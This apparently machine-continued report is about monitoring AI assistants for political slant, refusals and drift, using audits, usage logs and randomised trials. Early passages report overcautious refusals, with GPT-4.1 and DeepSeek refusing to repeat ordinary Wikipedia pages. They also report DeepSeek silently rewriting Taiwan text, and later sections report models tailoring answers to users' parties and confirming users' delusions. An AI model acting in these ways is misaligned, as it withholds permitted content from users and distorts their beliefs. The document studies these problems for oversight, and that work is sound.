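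Metaxa also helped build AI Watchman, a system that tracks what models refuse to write. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the text of each page, then searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't repeat".

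Refusals were rare overall, ranging from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but they varied by subject. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, as Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication. Metaxa and Engler report that it returned to 0% a week later. OpenAI had announced no change, and the timing alone doesn't show that politics caused the shifts.

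These percentages come from few pages. The researchers collected at most ten pages per topic, and two pages account for the whole rise on abortion. They also requested each page only once per round, so a borderline page could switch between acceptance and refusal by chance. With 52 topic categories, a test at the 5% level would give two or three false alarms per model per round, on average.

To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 several requests 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although AI Watchman had not recorded a refusal of that page before. The researchers conclude that refusals probably increased. But they had no similar reruns from before the rise, so although the results show that GPT-4.1 often refused the abortion pages in September,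 they don't show how much it had changed.

Metaxa and Engler now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. That is about enough to detect a large change, since detecting a rise from 20% to 60% on a single prompt takes about 20 answers at each date. Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly runs without repetition would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, so running each prompt 20 times would cost roughly $220,000 to $290,000.

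Refusals are also the easiest part of assistant tone to code, but counting them can miss more important changes. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it sometimes wrote instead that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China", which AI Watchman did not count as a refusal. If a company replaced open refusals with rewritten answers, the recorded refusal rate would fall even as the company's influence on the content grew.

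### Sudden changes before the 2024 election

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, examined whole answers. They wrote 22 versions of each of 573 questions, most of them about the election, with some versions beginning with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". They sent these to 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports more than 16 million answers in total.

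The researchers distinguished questions whose answers could change with the news, such as who would win, from questions about settled facts, such as a candidate's earlier voting record. If answers about settled facts change, the model itself has probably changed. Most of the models also had no internet access, so they could not look up campaign news.

To compare such varied answers, the researchers converted each one into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far it was from the average answer to the same question:

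distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the embedding of the answer and v is the average embedding. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction.

Several models' answers changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and the changes lasted. A known update to GPT-4o explains the change on 2 October, but the researchers found no clear reason for the others. The 3 September change affected several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would be an odd coincidence if both companies had updated their models that day. The Perplexity model in the study also switched to another version that day, so the researchers may have changed something in their own software.

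The researchers did suspect their own set-up in another case. Answers from a version of GPT-4o with web search changed abruptly in mid-October, when more of them reached the study's length limit and were cut off. Auditors could check for such errors by also testing an unchanging model on their own computer, since any abrupt change in its answers would have to come from the audit itself.

The distance between embeddings shows that answers changed, but not in which direction. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that its forecast of Kamala Harris's popularity "still reflects a net unfavorable rating". A day later it referred more gently to "the challenges she faces in public perception". A change to harsher wording could have produced the same distance. Embeddings can therefore help auditors date a change, but they need to code the answers to find its direction.

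All the models also adjusted their answers to what users said about themselves. When a self-described Democrat asked about healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began with access and affordability. For a Republican, it began with that party's priorities, including less government involvement and lower costs. The content was similar, but the order and emphasis differed. If an assistant does this for all its users, its average answer may look balanced while Democrats and Republicans each hear more of what their own side stresses, and an audit whose prompts never mention a party would miss the difference.

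### Tests of bias that disagree

Schaul (2026) put 30 political questions to six models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* and limited each answer to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude.

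*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The rerun first removed the word limit, then all the other instructions, such as writing at a ninth-grade level. Finally, it left out questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, because few people in one of the parties held the position attributed to that party, and two AI models scored the remaining answers by stricter criteria.

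| What the test counted | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| The same, without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| The same, without any instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |
| Any preference for the left, in the answers from the row above | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| Left of centre overall, in the same answers | 67.4% | 15.8% |

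The last three rows describe the same answers. GPT-5.5 looks fairly balanced if neutrality means mentioning both sides, but clearly left-leaning if it means preferring neither. The stricter criteria come closer to measuring assistant tone, since an answer can mention both sides and still give one more weight. These rows are based on only 19 questions, each asked five times.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The test uses requests that express opposing political views and checks whether the model treats them with equal depth and engagement. A model would score badly if it wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other, but it would pass if it wrote equally good one-sided essays for both. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* describes an earlier round of tests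 in which the model that acknowledged opposing views most often did so in only 46% of its answers.

Anthropic's test would also miss the slant in the rent control example. A model could pass every mirrored pair, in which the user takes a side, and still open with the case for rent control slightly too often when someone asks a neutral question.

Even with an agreed definition, the result can depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading 250 prompts with GPT-5 instead of Claude. The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of replies in which one was polite but did not do what the user asked.

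By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting an even-handedness score of 99% for its newer models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site ran its own test, in which two Claude models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so a test this small cannot show whether Claude improved from 96% to 99%.

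OpenAI's stated aim is "objectivity", which allows a one-sided answer when the evidence is one-sided. If most economists think tariffs do harm, an objective answer may be critical of them, but the Washington Post would score it as left-leaning. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for military conquest, which made it more balanced by the newspaper's measure, though few people would call that an improvement.

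Some tests combine bias with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers four chatbots gave about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. A combined figure is little use for tracking bias, because it could stay the same if factual errors fell while bias increased.

### Advice on how to vote

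Voting advice is a more concrete outcome for auditors to measure than the balance of an essay. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment that Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki ran in the final week of Japan's February 2026 election campaign. They invented 36,300 voters with different genders, regions and views on 12 issues, and asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party each voter should support.

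All five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-wing views, although other parties held broadly similar positions. When the researchers gave the models no policy views, three of them mostly recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party. An audit that left out voters' policy views would therefore have found no general left-wing bias.

Hall and Miyazaki attribute the pattern to which news sites the models could access. The Communist Party's newspaper is free online, while Japan's major news outlets block AI companies from collecting their articles. The party's sites were among the sources the models cited most, which supports this explanation. Running the same profiles with those sites blocked would be a stronger test. If they are right, a newspaper that lifted its block could suddenly change the advice without any change to a model, so auditors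 should save the sources as well as the answers.

Researchers in Denmark built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a political questionnaire and tested which parties chatbots recommended to them. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that the chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never named either of two centre-right parties, the Conservatives and Venstre, as a first choice.

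When the models filled in a questionnaire themselves, they all scored at or left of the centre. No one would have expected from those scores that they would favour Liberal Alliance. A single left–right score can hide a slant towards particular parties.

### Changes are easier to detect than constant slants

Disagreement about neutrality matters less when auditors are looking for a change. Suppose a test makes every answer look more left-leaning than it is by some amount c. The difference between two dates is then

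(slant after + c) − (slant before + c) = slant after − slant before

so the error cancels out. The audit of Grok's "Explain this post" button also benefited from this, because it compared the same posts with and without one line of instructions.

The error cancels only if the questions, instructions and grader stay the same. Removing the word limit lowered GPT-5.5's left-only share by about 18 points although the model had not changed. An auditor who switches to a newer grading model should also use it to regrade the old answers. However, an audit that keeps a 30-word limit could miss an update that made ordinary answers longer and more balanced.

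Auditors can save money by checking often for any change and running a full audit only when they find one. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* (Chauvin) describes inexpensive tests of this kind for models offered through an *API*, which lets developers use a model in their own software. These tests would not detect a new system prompt that a company used only in its own app.

Comparing an assistant's answers over time doesn't reveal a slant that has always been there, and comparing providers doesn't reveal it either if they all share it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that political quizzes on seven chatbots showed little change in response to shifting politics in Washington, except in Grok. This is evidence that the other chatbots were stable, but they may have been slanted all along.

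Comparing models' answers about different subjects can sometimes reveal a slant that the models share. Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression than to criticise other governments. The finding doesn't show why, but one possible reason is that censorship leaves less criticism for the models to learn from. Rent control is much harder to test this way, because it is difficult to find a second policy that deserves exactly the same treatment.

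### From test questions to real conversations

Cen and colleagues used APIs because chatbot apps limited the number of questions and personalised their answers. With the apps, they would have needed new accounts every day to keep one day's questions from affecting the next day's answers. They acknowledge that the apps often behave differently from the APIs, and most people use the apps.

Real users also ask for help with emails, argue, and come back to a subject weeks later, none of which a list of questions covers. An audit that uses only questions may miss a slant in writing tasks, as the study of AI-edited posts showed.

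Auditors could imitate personalisation by creating accounts for invented users, such as a tenant in a large city or a retired landlord. But ten characteristics with two values each give 1,024 profiles. Asking 690 questions 20 times from every profile would produce about 14 million answers for a single date, nearly as many as the election study collected in four months.

Even then, the auditors would have to know how common each kind of conversation is:

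average slant = Σ (share of conversations × slant in those conversations)

If an assistant had a slant of 4 points on neutral questions about rent control and none on leading ones, and 90% of users asked leading questions, the average slant would be 0.4 points. If most users asked neutral questions, it would be more than 2 points. Outside auditors can measure the slant for each kind of question, but they rarely know what share of users ask each kind. They also can't tell from the answers whether users believed them.

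## What companies' usage logs can and cannot show

The company that runs an assistant stores users' conversations, so it can count how often they ask each kind of question. *Usage-log analysis* is the study of these stored conversations in aggregate, usually with a model classifying them so that no person reads them. It uses real conversations, which outside auditors struggle to imitate.

### How Anthropic Insights works

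Anthropic has published a detailed account of its own system, Anthropic Insights, which it originally called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the method, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how outside researchers have used it. A study of rent control would go through these steps:

1. The system draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
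2. Claude reads each conversation and answers a list of questions that the researchers wrote in advance. Some are multiple-choice, such as whether the reply opens with an argument for rent control, against it, or neither. Others are open, such as what the user wanted to know.
3. The system counts the multiple-choice answers. It turns each open answer into an embedding and sorts these with *k-means clustering*, which assigns each one to the nearest of k centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
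4. It drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum.
5. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a model then removes any group whose description contains private information.

The researchers get only the descriptions and counts. Anthropic relaxes these rules when it looks for misuse. It can then trace results to accounts, and a few authorised employees can read flagged conversations.

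Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

### OpenAI's studies and WildChat

OpenAI used a similar approach for a 2025 working paper with the Harvard economist David Deming. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the researchers studied 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. Harvard reports that nobody on the research team saw what users had written. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that the team could get results only for groups of at least 100 users. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to do something, and 11% expressed views or feelings without asking for anything.

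OpenAI now updates its usage figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* covers personal accounts up to September 2026 and breaks messages down by age group and by topics such as writing and technical help. These topics are too broad to show how many people discuss a disputed policy.

Qiu and colleagues searched the WildChat dataset for signs of lock-in. Unlike companies' own logs, WildChat is public, so anyone can read its conversations and check whether a model has classified them correctly. But it doesn't represent ordinary use well. Tamkin and colleagues found that many of its conversations were requests to write prompts for image generators, and Anthropic considers WildChat more casual and creative than conversations with Claude.

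### How much of the use is political

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, published by Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and democracy, estimates from the Anthropic Economic Index that politics accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. Anthropic (2026) produces the index by asking Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised conversations. Politics ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth an analysis or summary, and only 3% advice or a recommendation.

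Anthropic's own figures vary widely:

| Period | What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before the 2024 US election | Election-related use, all products | just over 1% |
| One week, reported in October 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| The same week | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | more than 5% |
| Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |

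The 2024 figure comes from Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). The October figures come from its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 conversations, and the Election Day figures come from its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

The 0.5% in the Free Systems analysis and the 0.51% in October are similar only by coincidence. The index counts conversations mainly about politics, and its category includes public records and some government filings. The 0.51% covers only elections and voting. The 5.75% includes any conversation that touches on politics, policy or social issues, even if the user was doing academic research or trying to use a government service. A student's essay on rent control might count as homework in the index and as public policy in the October analysis.

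The broad figure is probably a better estimate of exposure, because a slant can affect a homework essay as easily as a conversation about voting. But it also includes many conversations with little to slant, such as those about how to renew a benefit. To estimate exposure to a slant on rent control, researchers would need the share of conversations about rent control, whatever the user's purpose.

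They would also need to know how many different people had those conversations. If users have 20 conversations a month and political ones are spread at random, the share of users with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 10%

with the narrow figure, and about 69% with the broad one. But if the 0.5% came entirely from enthusiasts who spent half their conversations on politics, only 1% of users would be exposed. The published figures are shares of conversations, so they don't settle which of these is nearer the truth.

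People rarely ask Claude how to vote. In the October analysis, such requests made up about 0.01% of conversations, or at most about 25 in the sample. Anthropic found that they were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests. Voters have usually heard little about the less prominent ones elsewhere, so a slant in Claude's answers might have more influence there, even though these requests are a very small share of all conversations.

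### What happens when a state votes

The Free Systems researchers also used the index for a natural experiment. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May 2026, and eight of them had enough political conversations for Anthropic to publish figures for both April and May. The political share rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% in these eight states and barely changed in 22 states that voted later. The researchers estimate that a primary raised the share by about 20%.

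With only eight states, the rise could be a fluke, so the researchers made the same comparison for 210 topics. Only two rose more than politics in the states with May primaries. If the primaries had no effect and politics was as likely as any other topic to rank high, it would be in the top three about 1.4% of the time (3/210). They found no similar rise in conversations about geopolitics, personal finance or news. They think the true effect is larger, because Google searches for "primary election" had already risen in the eight states in April.

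On Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times what it had been in the October analysis. Exposure to political answers therefore changes with the calendar, and an assistant with a constant slant would reach far more voters just before they voted. A yearly average would hide this. But the natural experiment measured only what people asked about, not whether Claude's answers changed any votes.

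### Looking for distorted beliefs

Conversations sometimes contain signs of what users came to believe. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They studied *disempowerment*, which they define as having false beliefs, making value judgments that are not truly one's own, or acting against one's values. Since a conversation rarely reveals a person's values, they mainly measured the potential for each.

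A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a four-step scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential was rarer for value judgments and actions. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software development.

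In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because people often don't return to tell an assistant what they later thought or did.

The classifier's errors could also have inflated these rates. More than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-step scale. If it wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the rate for severe belief distortion. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

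The study was designed to find conversations that had gone visibly wrong. Its scale counts biased information as moderate distortion, but in the rent control example each answer is accurate and gives both sides. Claude would probably rate every answer "none", so the slant would not appear in the results.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, which does not fit a simple effect of the release.

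Part of the increase came from more conversations about high-risk subjects such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those subjects. A change in why people leave ratings may also have contributed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model halves the complaints, the worrying share rises from 2% to 2.5% (20/800), even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same.

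Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, and also to those in which they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Ratings are therefore an unreliable way to detect a slant that users agree with.

### What outside researchers could ask

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use Anthropic Insights for their own studies. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied what work people give to Claude. The University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers.

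Each research team wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic's staff checked all group descriptions before passing them on, and edited or withheld less than 5% in each study, sometimes because they described ways around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic could also ask for corrections to how the researchers described the method and data, but had no say over their conclusions.

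The outside groups couldn't read the Claude conversations, which made mistakes hard to find. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions from the results because it suspected the wording had led to false descriptions.

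Anthropic also had privacy researchers at Imperial College London attack the results. They had two weeks, the published group descriptions and $1,000 of Claude credit. They could not identify any user, but they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source program because the group's description repeated some of the program's distinctive wording.

Anthropic plans to respond by raising its minimum group sizes substantially. This would protect users better but make narrow topics harder to study. If rent control came up in one conversation in 10,000, a run of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations, already too few to meet a minimum of 50.

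### Warm replies and cheerful users

The Oxford group's early results are the most directly relevant to assistant tone. Users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and they tended to push back when it refused or disagreed.

The link may exist because warm replies cheered people up, or because cheerful users got warmer replies. The classifier could also have produced some of it. Claude rated both sides of each conversation from the same text, so a friendly exchange might have led it to rate both as warmer than they were. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem of cause and effect by randomly assigning people to warm or cold assistants. The Oxford study has the advantage of covering conversations people chose to have, with an assistant that nobody had altered for an experiment.

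### What the logs leave out

Most users never tell an assistant what they think of rent control, and those who do are probably unusual. Someone who asks for a speech against it may be a student who supports it. If users' messages became steadily more favourable to rent control, the cause might be rising rents changing minds across the whole country, not the assistant. Logs alone can't be used to check this, because they contain no messages from people who don't use the assistant.

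Each study in the pilot also used a new random sample, so nobody could see whether a particular person's views changed. Anthropic treats the new samples as a privacy protection because they make it harder to identify people by combining studies. It says it would reconsider its privacy rules if it supported studies that track changes over time.

Companies can technically follow the same users over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a random 0.1% of new accounts and found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Someone who has had an assistant for six months may therefore read more slanted answers than a new user. But OpenAI measured only how much people used ChatGPT and for how many things. To look for changes in belief, it would have to examine what the same people wrote about politics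 over several months, which is far more sensitive.

### When the classifier has the same slant

The 94% accuracy in the artificial test applies to topics. Anthropic warns that it did not validate questions in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. A study of slant would depend on such judgments. When researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it finds one, however small. A question about which side a reply favours therefore needs to allow the answer "neither".

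The open-ended groups are unsuitable for tracking change. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, so a group may grow from one month to the next only by chance. Claude also tends to exaggerate when it describes the groups. For example, it may call replies that simply agree with the user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is.

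A classifier may also share the slant it is supposed to detect. Claude will probably write about rent control in a way that it also rates as balanced, even if the answer is slanted. As with audits, this error matters less when researchers compare two dates, provided it stays constant. However, Tamkin and colleagues planned to use the latest Claude models as they became available, so the classifier could change along with the assistant.

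Suppose that an update raises the share of replies that favour rent control from 10% to 15%. If the new classifier considers a third of those replies balanced, it will report

15% × 2/3 = 10%

and the increase will disappear. A company that has deleted the old conversations cannot regrade them, but it could keep running the old classifier alongside the new one. It could also run both on WildChat, which stays the same, to see how far their standards differ, although the difference might not be the same for Claude's own conversations.

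A model from another company might not share Claude's slant, but it would be only a partial check, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly tilted posts the same way. Anthropic could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, so that no conversations left the company.

### Signals of drift that logs could still supply

The most useful data companies could publish may be a breakdown of how people ask about each disputed topic. For rent control, it would give the shares of requests that are neutral questions, leading questions and writing tasks, and the share of users who had raised the subject at all. Outside auditors could test the assistant on each kind of request and use the shares to weight the results into an average slant. Claude would only have to classify requests, a task closer to what Anthropic has validated than judging whether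 a reply is fair.

Companies could also track the tone of real replies. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release, so that it could compare the two models. If a sample of 250,000 conversations were split evenly in this way and 5.75% of them were political, each half would contain about 7,200 political conversations. On a yes-or-no measure such as whether the reply opens with a left-leaning argument, the minimum detectable effect would be about

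2.8 × √(0.5/7,200) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

if every conversation contained a relevant argument. With only the 0.51% about elections or voting, it would be almost 8 points.

Detecting a two-point tilt on rent control alone would take far more data. Each version would need 9,800 conversations about rent control, and if one conversation in 10,000 is on that topic, finding them means searching 98 million. At the rate Tamkin and colleagues reported, this would cost about $48,000 per version, though first using a cheap filter to pick out conversations about housing could greatly reduce the cost.

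A new model can also change what people ask. If it attracts more users who want arguments against rent control, its replies will contain more of those arguments even if it answers each question as the old one did. The company should therefore compare replies to the same kinds of question. This would prevent the most obvious false alarm, though some differences between the users would remain.

The wording of users' questions might hint at what they believe. If more people started asking why rent control fails instead of whether it works, opinion among users might have shifted. A company could check whether the change followed an update, and whether it was absent on subjects where the assistant's tone had stayed the same. But people also copy questions from the news, and a campaign against rent control could change their wording within days. A change in wording would be a reason to survey users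 about their beliefs.

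## What AI companies and regulators could monitor

An AI company can survey its users and choose which version of its assistant each one gets. It can therefore run a randomised trial of every update, with far more people than outside researchers could recruit.

### How a company could monitor its updates

Before releasing an update, the company would test the old and new versions with the same neutral questions and mirrored pairs of requests, then list the subjects on which the assistant's tone had changed. An outside organisation could keep some of the questions secret, because a company that knew them all could train its model to pass.

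The company would then set up a *holdout group* of randomly chosen users who stay on the earlier version for comparison. It would ask users to volunteer before randomly assigning them to the old or new version, which avoids selection bias between the groups.

Both groups would answer a short survey before the release and again one, three and six months later. The survey would ask about facts and opinions, and about how strongly people held their views. It would also cover subjects on which the assistant's tone had not changed, where the groups should not diverge. The questions should appear outside the conversation so that the assistant's wording cannot affect the answers.

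Under the assumptions used for panel surveys, a company would need about 4,900 people per group to detect an effect of 0.034 SD. It would need about 56,000 per group to detect an effect of 0.01 SD, the rough estimate for a two-point tilt on rent control. If one in 50 invited users completed the surveys, filling two groups of that size would require inviting 5.6 million people, or just under 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

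Aggregate log measures would show how many people in each group had raised a subject and what kind of replies they got. If the surveys found a gap between the groups on rent control, but the logs showed that hardly anyone had discussed housing, the gap would probably be due to chance.

A new model may also be more accurate or give longer answers, so comparing its users with a holdout group that keeps the old model doesn't isolate the effect of tone. To test whether tone caused a shift in beliefs, the company could give a third group the new model with instructions to use the old model's tone. If this group's beliefs stayed close to the holdout group's, tone would be the likely cause.

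As in the Facebook and Instagram trials, the comparison would miss most of the influence that passes between people. The company could capture some of it if it delayed the update by a few months in randomly chosen regions, but it would then have dozens of units to compare instead of thousands.

The holdout group also couldn't last indefinitely. As the old model fell behind newer ones, its users would leave or switch to a rival, and those who stayed would no longer be comparable with the other group.

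### Ten false alarms a week

Suppose the company tracks 200 attitudes and compares the two groups every week, testing each attitude at the 5% level. Even if the update has changed nothing, it should expect

200 × 0.05 = 10

false alarms a week, or 520 a year. If the tests were independent, only about one week in 29,000 would pass without any. In practice many attitudes go together, so the alarms would come in clusters, but the average would still be ten.

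If five attitudes had really shifted, each by an amount that the test detects 80% of the time, a typical week would produce four true alarms and about ten false ones. A company that adjusted its assistant after every alarm would mostly be reacting to chance, and could create a slant where there had been none.

Stricter rules reduce the false alarms but also miss more real shifts. The last column below gives the chance of catching a shift that the simple test would catch 80% of the time.

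| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per week | Chance of catching the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Test every attitude at the 5% level | 10 | 80% |
| Test every attitude at the 0.025% level | 0.05 | 19% |
| Test at the 5% level, then confirm in a second sample | 0.25 | 64% |
| Test only four subjects, at the 1.25% level | 0.05 | 62% |

The 0.025% level comes from the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. To restore an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the company would need about 2.6 times as many people.

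Confirmation works better because few chance results recur in the same direction among different people. It takes longer, however, and needs a second sample.

The last rule uses the pre-release comparison of answers. If it shows a change in the assistant's tone on only four of the 200 subjects, the company can ignore the other 196. But the company will miss any belief shift on a subject where the comparison failed to detect a change in tone.

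The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is a compromise that limits the share of alarms that are false. It ranks the attitudes by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. It then compares the p-value in place k with

k × q / 200

where q is the share of false alarms that the company will accept, on average. Every attitude down to the last one below its limit counts as an alarm. Suppose q is 10% and the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.006. The limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025, so there are four alarms if no later attitude passes. The Bonferroni correction would allow only one. This procedure suits an update that moves many attitudes at once. If only one attitude moves, the chance of catching it is about 25%.

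Weekly tests are poor at finding a small gap that persists. A running total, which statisticians call a *CUSUM*, does this better:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + g(t) − 0.25)

Here g(t) is the gap in week t, measured in standard errors. Chance gaps mostly cancel out over time, so S grows mainly when a gap persists. A constant gap of half a standard error has an 8% chance of triggering the simple test in any one week. If the company keeps a second total for gaps in the other direction and raises an alarm when either total reaches 8, it will catch this gap after about 29 weeks on average. The 200 attitudes would together produce about one false alarm every two weeks. These figures assume new respondents each week. If the same people answered every time, the same chance differences would recur instead of cancelling out.

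### What each kind of evidence would catch

The table gives rough estimates for four threats. It leaves out media-effects research and mathematical models, which help researchers decide what to look for but do not detect a shift themselves.

| Evidence and who has it | Sudden instruction change | Slow drift across model generations | Slant shared by all providers | Personalised slants that cancel out on average |
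|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated audits (outside researchers, companies) | Caught in days or weeks, if it lasts that long | Caught after a year or more, if questions and grader stay the same | Mostly missed, though comparing subjects sometimes helps | Missed, unless test accounts have political histories |
| Usage logs (companies) | Caught in days on common subjects | Caught after a year or more, if the company keeps its old classifier | Probably missed, because the classifier may share the slant | Caught in weeks, if the company compares replies to users on each side |
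| Holdout group with surveys (companies) | Caught in months, if the holdout keeps the old instructions | Missed between neighbouring versions | Missed | Caught in months, if the company groups users by their earlier views |
| Trials that assign people an assistant (academics, companies) | Too slow, but can measure the effect of a similar change | Caught in months, by comparing archived models | Caught in months, with a group that has no assistant or a balanced one | Caught in months, if researchers group users by their earlier views |
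| Panel surveys (pollsters, academics) | Probably missed | Shift visible after years, cause unclear | Shift visible after years, cause unclear | Wider spread visible after years, cause unclear |
| Natural experiments (academics) | Caught a year or more later, if the date is known and some people were unexposed | Mostly missed, for lack of a clear date | Caught only where access arrived at different times | Caught only if researchers measure the spread |

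"Caught" in the table means that the evidence would usually reveal a large enough effect. A two-point tilt on a rarely discussed subject could escape every method.

A sudden change in an assistant's instructions is the easiest threat for a company to detect, because the company can keep a dated record of every change and use software to flag any that nobody approved. Outsiders could use the same record if the company published it. Without that record, a weekly audit would probably miss a change that lasted a few hours, like the one to Grok's instructions in May 2025.

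Tests that compare each version only with the previous one can miss slow drift. Suppose a company accepts any change of up to 3 percentage points, and the share of answers that open with the case for rent control rises by 1 point in each of six releases. Every release passes, but the share ends up 6 points higher. The company should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed early one. Keeping an old model available for test questions costs much less than keeping users on it for years.

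A slant shared by all providers is harder to find, partly because conversations are private. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, point out that when a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can say so in public. Nobody does this for the answers that AI assistants give millions of people in private. A company could test for a shared slant in two ways, both of which require someone to decide what counts as balanced. It could give some volunteers an assistant that experts from several political sides had judged balanced, or it could compare its users' opinion shifts with those in deliberative polls.

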